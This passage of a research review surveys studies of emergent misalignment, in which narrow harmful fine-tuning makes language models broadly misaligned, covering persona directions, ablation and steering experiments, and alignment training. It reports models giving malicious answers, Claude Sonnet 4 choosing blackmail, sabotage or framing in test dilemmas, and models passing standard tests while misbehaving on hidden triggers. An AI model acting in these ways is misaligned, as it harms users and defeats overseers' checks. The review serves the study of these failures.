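The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead reduced the score to 0.5%.

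This fast recovery fits the idea that fine-tuning strengthens or weakens characters the model already has. But it is weak evidence that the malicious character existed before the harmful training, because the model was only returning to its earlier behaviour. The recovery was also incomplete, since some kinds of misbehaviour remained above their original levels after 180 steps, and the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. The health advice seems to have suppressed the broader misbehaviour without fully removing the tendency to write insecure code.

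*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that re-aligned models at first seemed to resist further harmful training. After the researchers corrected an unintended difference in the training data, they could misalign and re-align the models repeatedly.

### Extracting the directions first

The most complete test so far is by Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. It uses Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an Alibaba chat model, and extracts the directions before any harmful fine-tuning. The method keeps the text the same and changes only the description of its author:

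1. The model answers a question under a neutral prompt.
2. It processes that answer again after a prompt that describes the author as dangerously reckless, and once more after a prompt that describes the author as careful.
3. For each layer, the researcher averages the activations over the answer's tokens and subtracts the careful version from the reckless one.

Since the answer is identical both times, the difference can't come from what it says. It must come from the preceding prompt.

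Nadaf repeated this for 12 questions in each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. With 24 layers, that gave 288 difference vectors per domain, from which Nadaf kept the four strongest directions. All possible mixtures of these directions form a four-dimensional subspace. If the columns of U and V are the directions for two domains, their overlap is:

overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² / 4

The double bars again mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 if the two subspaces are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. It averaged 0.513 across pairs of domains. Random four-dimensional subspaces of this model's 5,120-dimensional residual stream would overlap by 4/5,120 on average, or about 0.00078, so the measured overlap was 657 times chance.

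That ratio is so large mainly because chance overlap is tiny in a space this size. Directions for writing style, such as formal or casual, overlapped even more across domains, at 0.801. The prompts also describe recklessness in similar terms, which may account for some of the overlap between persona directions. But the persona directions captured more than style. When Nadaf combined the four domains into a shared persona subspace and a shared style subspace, the two overlapped by only 0.182.

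### Blocking and adding the directions

To test whether these directions cause misalignment, Nadaf used up to four of them at each of three middle layers. If the columns of Q are the directions at one layer, this operation removes them from the activation h:

h ← h − QQᵀh

This formula extends the earlier one from ablating a single direction to ablating several. Nadaf applied it throughout LoRA fine-tuning on risky financial advice, then switched it off before testing the model. The test therefore measured what the weights had learned while those directions were ablated.

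For the opposite test, Nadaf added the strongest direction u at each of the three layers of the original model:

h ← h + αsu

Here s is the typical length of an activation at that layer, so α = 0.3 adds a vector 30% as long as a typical activation. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers, as scored by a larger Qwen model:

| Intervention | Persona directions | Random directions | No intervention |
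|---|---|---|---|
| Removed from activations during training | 0.0% | 27.5% | 27.7% |
| Removed from activations after training | 17.7% | 28.2% | 27.9% |
| Removed from the weight gradient during training | 26.6% | – | 26.7% |
| Added to the original model, α = 0.3 | 45.4% | 0.0% | – |

When Nadaf blocked the persona directions, none of the 2,100 answers tested was misaligned, and the answers became more coherent. After a second pass over the data, 0.02% of answers were misaligned, compared with 25.3% without blocking. Blocking had the same effect with training data on extreme sports.

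In the original model, misalignment rose with the strength of the added direction, from 0.3% at α = 0.15 to 5.6% at 0.20 and 19.8% at 0.25. At α = 0.3, 98% of the answers were still coherent. At 0.5, fewer than 5% were, so answers at that strength provide little evidence about the model's character.

A direction derived from descriptions of harmful guidance makes a model give harmful answers across many subjects, as a trait axis should. This breadth is more informative than the harmfulness itself, which is expected given how the direction was derived. Blocking the directions during training provides stronger evidence, because the training data never mentioned the reckless author and the model could, in principle, have learned to give bad financial advice another way.

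### Why constraining the weights didn't work

Removing the same directions from the weight gradient had no effect on misalignment, and the model still learned to give bad financial advice. The gradient determines how training changes each weight. Nadaf filtered it for the matrices that write to the residual stream, so their updates could not write directly along the persona directions.

For example, suppose layer 20 already turns some other direction, u, into the persona direction p. If training is prevented from writing p directly, it can still change layer 10 to write u, which layer 20 then turns into p. Removing p from the activations works no matter which weights produced it. The toxicity studies similarly found that small changes in many early neurons combined into one shift later in the network.

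The direct route through the weights also had some effect. When Nadaf kept only the part of the gradient along the persona directions, 11.5% of answers were misaligned. But in three published misaligned versions of the same model, the part of the weight update along these directions was only 0.3% of its total size, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment. So a trait can occupy only a few directions in the activations even when the weight changes that produce it lie mostly elsewhere.

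The gradient experiments trained only two kinds of matrix in each layer, while the activation experiments trained seven, so each result is best compared with its own control, as in the table.

### What did blocking remove?

The blocked model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour. The fine-tuned model gave the intended kind of bad advice in 90% of scored answers to questions in its own domain without blocking, and in none with blocking. A model that hasn't learned to give bad financial advice can't generalize that behaviour to other topics.

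Bad financial advice may itself be an expression of recklessness, in which case the narrow and broad behaviour would disappear together. Alternatively, the model may need the blocked directions to portray any bad character, as well as to become one. Nadaf did not run the test that could distinguish these explanations, and used the same alignment score for both results, so anything that made the answers more aligned would automatically lower the score for the narrow behaviour.

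The random control was also incomplete. Nadaf removed the same number of random directions as persona directions, but the random directions account for very little of a typical activation, and the persona directions account for more. A stricter control would remove other directions that account for as much of the activation as the persona directions do.

Misalignment still fell to 0.0% when Nadaf removed the part of the persona directions shared with a direction for the model's assistant character and blocked only the remainder. Nadaf's test addresses the possibility that blocking the full persona directions could have worked by damaging that character, since their average cosine similarity with the assistant direction was 0.565.

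Nadaf also describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) that helps with some of these problems. They blocked a persona direction throughout LoRA training on a coding task, which reduced broad misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they blocked a random direction. The model still learned the narrow coding skill. However, the misalignment rate was low even without blocking, and the persona direction didn't explain all of it.

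Removing Nadaf's directions from an already misaligned model eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment. Either the trained model also expresses the trait in other ways, or removing directions while a model answers is less effective than removing them during training. In earlier work, Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) penalised movement along a trait direction during training, and the model began to represent the trait along other directions. The few directions that researchers can extract may therefore capture only part of how a model represents a trait.

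### Was it a judgement about the author?

Nadaf interprets the directions as the model's representation of who is writing. On this account, the model treats bad advice as evidence of a reckless author and carries that inference over to other topics. This would explain why insecure code written for a class on security had little effect in the original study.

To test this, Nadaf calculated how the very first training step would change a margin:

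margin = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)

Both answers respond to a question unrelated to the training data. In 69% of 75 groups of questions, a training step on insecure code raised the margin more than a step on the same code with an educational purpose. But the difference was only about 7% of the increase they shared. Relative to the size of the step, ordinary chat data raised the margin even more than insecure code did.

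The trained models' answers didn't support the account either. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The evidence that misalignment depends on persona directions is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the model reaches them by inferring the author's intentions. The blocking results come from models trained on bad advice, and Nadaf did not repeat those experiments with insecure code.

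### Do different harmful tasks change the same thing?

If harmful training uses a trait that the model already represents, separate training runs should change similar parts of the model. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* (2025) supports this prediction. Weight updates from different harmful tasks had high cosine similarities and shared low-dimensional subspaces. Interpolating between the weights of two misaligned models also produced consistently harmful models, as expected if both updates work through the same mechanism.

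However, similar updates don't show that the mechanism existed before fine-tuning, because runs that start from the same model can resemble one another for other reasons. In the earlier rank measurements, even the updates from instruction tuning and from training on Wikipedia overlapped far more than random directions would. Similarity between harmful updates is stronger evidence if it clearly exceeds their similarity to harmless ones.

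Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared attention heads in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, trained respectively on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They scored 368 heads in each model by how far the head's output moved the original model along a misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models, and even one shared head would be very unlikely by chance.

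They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with the original model's outputs. Misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance model, from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model. Replacing the outputs of random heads from the same layers had little effect in the finance and sports models and lowered the medical model's rate only to 33.5%. The shared heads were also partly interchangeable between models. But the test used only nine questions, and heads that matter for many tasks might appear in all three lists regardless of the training data.

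This agreement between tasks also has limits. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on advice had similar misalignment directions, but these had little in common with those from models trained on code.

### Villains on the web

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended OpenAI's approach to four open models and looked for the kinds of text behind the features. They trained each model on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and a comparison version on good advice in the same subject. Subtracting one version's feature strengths from the other's removes changes that come only from the subject.

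The features that increased included ones for jailbreak characters, sarcasm and manipulation, while features for refusal and for being an assistant decreased. Promising features were selected by their descriptions and added one at a time to the models trained on good advice. The table gives the number of features that caused misalignment and the highest misalignment rates from steering and from harmful fine-tuning. The steering rates include only strengths at which at most 10% of answers were incoherent.

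| Model | Features tested | Caused misalignment | Highest rate from one feature | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

Most of the selected features had no effect, but on average they had a larger effect than random ones. In the three smaller models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with features drawn at random from the 200 that had increased most. The best rates for these random features averaged no more than 0.2%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected features.

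A feature that can cause misalignment isn't necessarily the one that training used. In Gemma 2 and Qwen, subtracting the feature that caused the most misalignment failed to re-align the fine-tuned models in every subject. Subtracting another Gemma 2 feature, which produces megalomaniac declarations, reduced misalignment to about 1% in all three subjects. How much a feature increased during training didn't predict how much misalignment it could cause.

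To find text that activates these features, Vetter and colleagues searched one million web documents from the open collection used to train Olmo 3. The strongest matches included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic political opinion. The developers of the four models haven't published their pretraining data, so this collection is only a substitute for it. The search also finds only text that activates a feature now, which may not be the text that created it.

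Training on the matching documents mostly strengthened the intended features, but it didn't make the models coherently misaligned. Even after another model had cleaned up the documents and given each one a suitable user request, the highest misalignment rate was only 4.6%, and the model that reached it answered incoherently 32% of the time. When a model instead wrote new requests and answers inspired by the documents, training on these made Gemma 3 misaligned in 10.4% of its answers, with fewer than 10% incoherent. With the same settings, training on requests and answers inspired by random documents led to 4.0% misaligned answers.

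The harmful subject matter therefore contributes to the effect but isn't enough on its own. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches the model to act as a character it learned in pretraining when it answers as the assistant. A model can represent a villain in a story without answering users as one, but training on examples written as an assistant's replies could lead it to do so. They did not separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from the effect of having a model write the text.

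### How early do trait directions appear?

All these steering and blocking experiments used models that had already been through assistant training. To find out when trait directions form, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues studied evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour in 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B from different points in pretraining (*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, 2026).

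An early pretrained model can't follow an instruction to be evil, so the researchers described a character called Alex and had the model continue a text about what Alex would do. To get a direction for each trait, they averaged the activations for coherent continuations that showed the trait and subtracted the average for continuations written under the opposite description. Usable directions first appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, roughly 13 billion tokens. The directions may have formed earlier, because the method only works once the model can write coherent text. The direction for evil reached nearly its full effect at about this point, but the one for humour was still weak at the end of pretraining.

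Directions from early in pretraining could also steer the finished chat model, although the earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. That is far more than chance in a space of 4,096 dimensions, but only about 9% of the early direction's squared length lies along the later one (0.3² = 0.09). The model had an early version of the trait, which changed considerably as pretraining went on.

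The results were less clear in Apertus-8B, another open model. Its earliest saved version, from 1.4% of the way through pretraining, already had trait directions. But directions for evil taken from before 13 trillion tokens hardly affected the chat model. Evil is the trait most relevant to emergent misalignment, and the evidence that an early direction for it still affects a model after assistant training therefore comes mainly from Olmo.

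Changing the pretraining data is a more direct way to study where a trait comes from. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that removing text about AI from 550 billion tokens of training data made models less misaligned, and that adding synthetic examples of well-behaved AI helped much more. But according to Nadaf, models trained on each of the study's four versions of the data still became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. Text about AI is therefore unlikely to be the only source of the traits that narrow training uses. Another source could be stories about human villains, which such filtering would not remove.

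### What was already there?

There is good evidence that chat models can represent malicious or reckless characters before any training on harmful data. Nadaf extracted directions for such characters before that training, and OpenAI found its features using a dictionary based on pretraining text. The early directions in Olmo also make it likely that pretraining creates at least the beginnings of these traits, and the pretrained Qwen model that became misaligned after learning insecure code is consistent with this.

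The evidence that harmful fine-tuning needs these directions is narrower and comes mainly from the blocking experiments. These trained only one model on bad advice, and the blocking also removed the behaviour that the training was meant to teach. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's activations on a question before narrow training can predict how aligned its answer will be afterwards. This held for activations from both the pretrained and the chat model, so something present before the narrow training influences where misalignment appears, but the prediction could also reflect the type of question.

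The missing experiment is to extract the persona directions from a pretrained model, then block them while training its chat version on harmful data. Nadaf considers the first step the most valuable measurement still to make. If blocking those directions also prevented misalignment, the result would link the traits that form in pretraining to the ones that narrow training uses.

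## When does narrow training leave the broad trait alone?

Narrow harmful training doesn't always make a model broadly misaligned, even when the model has a trait axis that training could use. The outcome depends on the training method, the data and the model. It also depends on the prompt, because a misaligned model misbehaves more on prompts that resemble its training data. The effects of training in good behaviour can also stay narrow.

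### The same data, two training methods

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on the original 6,000 examples of insecure code, using either rank-32 LoRA or full fine-tuning. After LoRA, 3.4% of the chat model's answers to the eight standard questions were misaligned. After full fine-tuning, 0.3% were, about the same as after training on secure code. For the pretrained model, the rates were 1.8% after LoRA and 0.1% after full fine-tuning. Each figure combines four training runs, and one of the chat model's four LoRA runs didn't show the effect.

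They also varied the LoRA rank, which tests the online commenter's prediction that a low rank would favour broad misalignment:

| LoRA rank | Misaligned answers | Rate of insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

The prediction held in this model, but each row is a single run. The rank-64 updates also fitted the training data better than the rank-1 updates, so the amount of learning may matter as well as the rank. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions, misalignment was about 2% or less at every rank.

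Drake and Eberstadt computed a misalignment direction from the models' activations on misaligned and aligned answers, then compared it with the overall shift that training had caused. The cosine similarity was 0.17 at rank 1, 0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 after full fine-tuning, which suggests that full fine-tuning pushed the model away from misalignment.

That reversal is less certain than it looks. On ordinary answers to a different set of questions, the shift was negative for the LoRA-trained chat models too, although full fine-tuning still gave the lowest value. Full fine-tuning on secure code also moved the chat model away from the direction, nearly as far as insecure code did. The order of the methods is therefore reliable, but the movement away from the direction isn't a response to insecure code.

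### Is the trait a useful shortcut?

Narrow training should move a model along a trait axis only if doing so lowers the loss on the narrow data. Drake and Eberstadt measured this by steering the original chat model slightly along the misalignment direction while it predicted the training code. The loss on insecure code fell with a slope of −0.52, compared with about zero for a random direction. This is more direct evidence than earlier steering experiments gave. But the slope for secure code was −0.37, so about 70% of the benefit did not depend on the security flaws.

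After full fine-tuning, the slope on insecure code was only −0.004. The model had learned another way to predict the code, and moving towards misalignment no longer helped it do so.

Drake and Eberstadt propose that the outcome depends on the capacity of the update and on how far the task's natural solution is from broad misalignment. In their account, a low-rank update has little capacity to learn the details of writing insecure code, so it strengthens an existing malicious character that makes such code somewhat more likely. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn insecure code separately, because the natural solution is far from broad misalignment. The solution for bad medical advice is close, so learning it leads to broad misalignment under either method. In the chat model, training on bad medical advice produced 25% misaligned answers with LoRA and 22% with full fine-tuning.

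Explicitly harmful content isn't what makes a dataset "close". The table shows results after full fine-tuning on four datasets, averaged over the pretrained and chat models. The last column gives the size of the loss slope along the misalignment direction at the end of training:

| Training data | Rated explicitness of harm | Misaligned answers | Loss slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% | 0.004 |
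| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% | 0.150 |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% | 0.130 |
| Extreme sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% | 0.106 |

The most explicit dataset caused less misalignment than the other two kinds of advice, whereas the loss slope ranks all four datasets correctly by misalignment. But chance alone would give the right order about one time in 24, and the slopes come from models that had already finished training, so they describe the outcome better than they predict it.

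The size of the update doesn't explain the difference either. When Drake and Eberstadt penalised movement away from the original weights during full fine-tuning on insecure code, misalignment never rose above 1.1%, including when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model from learning to write insecure code.

Capacity is the better supported of the two explanations, though LoRA and full fine-tuning also differ in other ways, such as LoRA's intruder dimensions. Distance is still mostly a proposal, and the direct measure that Drake and Eberstadt tried barely separated medical advice from code. GPT-4o is also a difficult case, because insecure code does misalign it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) describes OpenAI's fine-tuning service as training all the weights. If so, the account holds only if insecure code lies closer to misalignment in GPT-4o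 than in Qwen, which nobody outside OpenAI can check.

### Moving the direction to another model

Drake and Eberstadt tested whether a misalignment direction works only in the model that harmful training produced, by adding directions from misaligned models to models that shared only their pretraining. They took one direction from a fine-tuned chat model and added it to the pretrained model, and took another from a fine-tuned pretrained model and added it to a chat model trained on secure code. On average, 2.83% of the answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same length.

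The effect is real but modest. On 20 new questions, the pretrained model gave misaligned answers 6.3% of the time with the direction added, 3.4% with a random direction and 3.8% with none. The effect is averaged over three training runs, because a fourth produced only one misaligned answer, too few to compute a direction.

When Drake and Eberstadt added the same kind of direction to the unmodified chat model, none of its 800 answers to the standard questions was misaligned. At the same strength, a persona vector they had built by prompting that chat model, without any harmful training, produced misaligned answers 11.5% of the time. The two directions overlapped only moderately, with cosine similarities of 0.35 to 0.55. The first direction may have produced no misaligned answers because it includes features specific to the insecure-code model, which don't correspond to misalignment in the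 original chat model.

### Why steering away can backfire

Steering a model away from a misalignment-causing direction during training can increase misalignment once the steering is removed. Drake and Eberstadt found this when they fully fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice and then tested them without steering. In the 32-billion-parameter model, misalignment rose from 19% to 28%, while steering with random directions lowered it to 12%. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it rose from 24% to 50%. Both increases appeared in all three training runs.

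They explain the increase as compensation. Suppose fitting the data requires a shift of 2 along the axis, and the researchers subtract 1 throughout training. The weights then have to supply a shift of 3, all of which remains when the researchers stop subtracting. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues had applied the same logic in reverse by adding a trait vector during training, so that the weights had to shift less toward the trait.

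Nadaf's blocking experiment, which eliminated misalignment, removed the component along the axis altogether, so moving along the axis was useless during training. Subtracting a fixed amount still lets the model move along it. The two studies also used different training methods, models and advice, so nobody has yet compared the two interventions directly.

Changing the apparent purpose of the data can prevent broad misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise, LoRA training gave no misaligned answers in three runs of 800 answers each. But the insecure share of the model's coherent code also fell, from about 28% to 10%. Standard tests can also miss misalignment that remains after such interventions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which models passed these tests but still misbehaved when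 the prompt contained certain triggers.

### One misalignment direction or several?

If every kind of harmful training moved a model along one axis, a direction from one misaligned model should work in another. Li and colleagues tested this with two versions of Olmo 3.1 32B, one trained on insecure code and the other on bad medical advice. They removed a direction from one layer of the medical model and measured its misalignment again:

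| Direction removed from the medical model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| Its own | 1.30% |
| The insecure-code model's | 15.28% |

Removing the insecure-code direction more than tripled the misalignment. The comparison didn't include a random direction, so some of the increase may come from disturbing that layer. But if both models shared a single axis, removing it would have reduced misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt found a milder version of this result in Qwen, where removing the medical model's own direction cut misalignment from 21% to 10%, but removing the insecure-code direction didn't reduce it.

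Models trained on bad advice have more in common with each other. In Olmo, the medical and financial directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for the medical and insecure-code directions. The three advice-trained models that Haseeb and Tahir studied also shared three attention heads. Copying the outputs of these heads from one model to another reproduced 59% to 119% of their original effect on the preference for misaligned answers. The same kind of intervention hardly changed a model trained on good medical advice. This is evidence that the models trained on bad advice share machinery, but the test included no model trained on code.

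Even the agreement between advice models may be overstated. All of a model's activations vary strongly along certain directions, which makes unrelated differences look alike. Drake and Eberstadt corrected for this, and the similarity between their financial and sports directions fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The highest remaining similarity between any two datasets was 0.27, for code and medicine. Repeated runs on insecure code gave similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, so random variation between runs can't explain the low similarity between datasets. They conclude that misalignment occupies several partly related directions.

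The form of the data matters too. Li and colleagues rewrote the medical advice as functions in a program and the insecure code as answers to requests for advice. For the same content, the code format caused about half as much misalignment on average. In Qwen, the medical direction had a similarity of 0.46 with the direction from medical advice written as code, but 0.80 with the direction from a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Such tastes aren't malicious, so malice can't be the only thing the advice models share.

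### Which questions are affected?

Misalignment also spreads unevenly within one model. Li and colleagues gathered 822 real user requests that a model could answer harmfully, and measured how far the original model's activations on each request were from its average activations on the training prompts. After harmful fine-tuning, closer requests tended to get more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that closer requests always got more harmful answers.

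This correlation was measured over groups of up to 20 requests, at whichever layer gave the best result, so the prediction for a single request would be weaker. Distance also did not predict the effect of adding a random token to the end of a question, although such small changes could considerably alter how harmful the answers were.

Li and colleagues take the pattern as evidence against a general evil persona. When they instead told the original models to be evil, the average correlation was only −0.08, but individual models ranged from −0.66 (Olmo) to 0.69 (Gemma). A gradual decline with distance also fits the earlier rank-1 example, in which training on medical text shifted cooking less than medicine. The result rules out a switch that makes the model equally evil everywhere, but a trait axis with a graded trigger remains possible.

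How closely a prompt resembles the training data depends on its task as well as its topic. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models on harmful examples, one for each pairing of three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising). Misalignment carried over to a new topic more easily than to a new task. A model that had learned to tutor harmfully in one subject tended to do so in the others, but was less likely to write harmful critiques. Misalignment transferred strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both let the model tell the user what to do.

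The effects of narrow training also spread further to other topics when the model had originally learned the task better. Askin and colleagues found this in a small model that they trained from scratch on an artificial language, which let them control its whole training history. Every task had two possible answers, such as the last item in a sequence or the first. Pretraining included both answers, "alignment" training taught the model to give one, and narrow training then taught it to give the other on a single topic.

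They suggest that once a model has learned a task well, it uses the same mechanism for all topics, so changing it for one topic changes it for the rest. The data fit this idea, but there were only six tasks, and the link was weaker once they controlled for how well the narrow training had worked. More exposure to the "misaligned" answers in pretraining roughly doubled the spread to other topics for the hardest task, from about 7% to 15%, but made little difference for the easiest. Nothing in this language resembles malice or character, so reusing a mechanism can produce broad effects without any trait axis.

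### Rival explanations

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the cause of the broad effect as contested. Three other explanations make different predictions from a trait axis.

A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so many of their directions overlap. If two features have a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding 2 units of one raises the reading of the other by 0.6. Training on bad advice could therefore strengthen nearby harmful features without the model representing a character that connects them. If so, the spread should depend on how close the features are, whereas a trait axis can also connect behaviours that have little else in common.

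The influence of distance fits the overlap account. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that fine-tuning shifts training and test prompts in more similar directions when their activations overlap more. But those measurements compare prompts, not features, and a trait axis with a graded trigger would give the same result, so they can't distinguish between the two accounts.

**Erosion of earlier alignment.** Giordani (2025) argues in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes the effects of assistant training and lets the pretrained model's behaviour return. He measured the probability that three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave to the words of an answer in which the assistant wishes it could kill dangerous humans. The probability was low for the chat model and much higher for the pretrained and misaligned models, which gave similar values. Erosion would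 produce this similarity, but so could any process that makes harmful answers more likely.

If erosion caused the misalignment, a model should also become misaligned whenever training moves it back towards its pretrained state. Drake and Eberstadt measured this movement in four chat models, trained on secure or insecure code with LoRA or full fine-tuning. All four moved back in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of −0.75 to −0.80, but only the one trained on insecure code with LoRA was clearly misaligned. LoRA on insecure code also misaligned the pretrained model, which had no assistant training to lose. Erosion may contribute in other models, but it isn't enough to explain the effect here.

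Costa and Vicente propose that harmful training makes a model worse at keeping characters distinct. They had models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 people, ten times per question. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest possible rating 73% of the time, compared with 19% before training and 48% after training on secure code. Its answers in the same role also became less consistent.

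A pure shift along a trait axis would move every character equally and leave the differences between them unchanged. Costa and Vicente tested whether training does this in Qwen3-235B, using 1,000 characters. They measured the participation ratio, which indicates how many directions the differences occupy and doesn't change when everything shifts together. In the last layer, it fell by 10.5% after training on insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than after secure code. Averaged over all layers, the extra fall was only half a percentage point.

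Training therefore caused something other than a uniform shift, mainly near the output. The measurement covers one training run for each kind of code. A trait axis could also produce this result if training moved some characters further than others. Costa and Vicente accept that a model can move towards a malicious character and lose distinctions between characters at the same time. The decisive experiment, which they propose, is to preserve the original questionnaire answers during harmful training and test whether the assistant still becomes misaligned.

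### Alignment training can stay narrow too

Developers want a small amount of good training data to improve a model's character everywhere, which is the opposite of emergent misalignment. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which Claude could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22% of cases.

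They first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. Even on the test that the data imitated, the rate fell only to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, it fell to about 3%, and adding more data lowered it to about 1%. But training on scenarios like the test didn't reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. The training had mostly taught the model to behave well in that kind of scenario, which made the remaining problems harder to detect.

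Kutasov and colleagues also trained on a very different dataset, in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this data matched the improvement from about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better in the audits. The quality of the reasoning was crucial. When they didn't have Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should act), the misalignment rate was 19%.

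This narrowness contrasts with how easily researchers re-align a misaligned model. Askin and colleagues found that good examples from almost any topic and task restored good behaviour broadly. But that model already had an aligned character from its earlier training, so the examples only had to bring it back. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude reverted to what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories, because the great majority of its alignment training was ordinary chat that didn't involve using software tools. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

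They therefore tried to change those expectations directly. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although these texts looked nothing like the test. The improvement also lasted through later reinforcement learning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different sets of intended values, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning. The models generalised to different values. This suggests that how far and in which direction a model generalises from a few good examples depends partly on what it has already learned about the character they are meant to illustrate.
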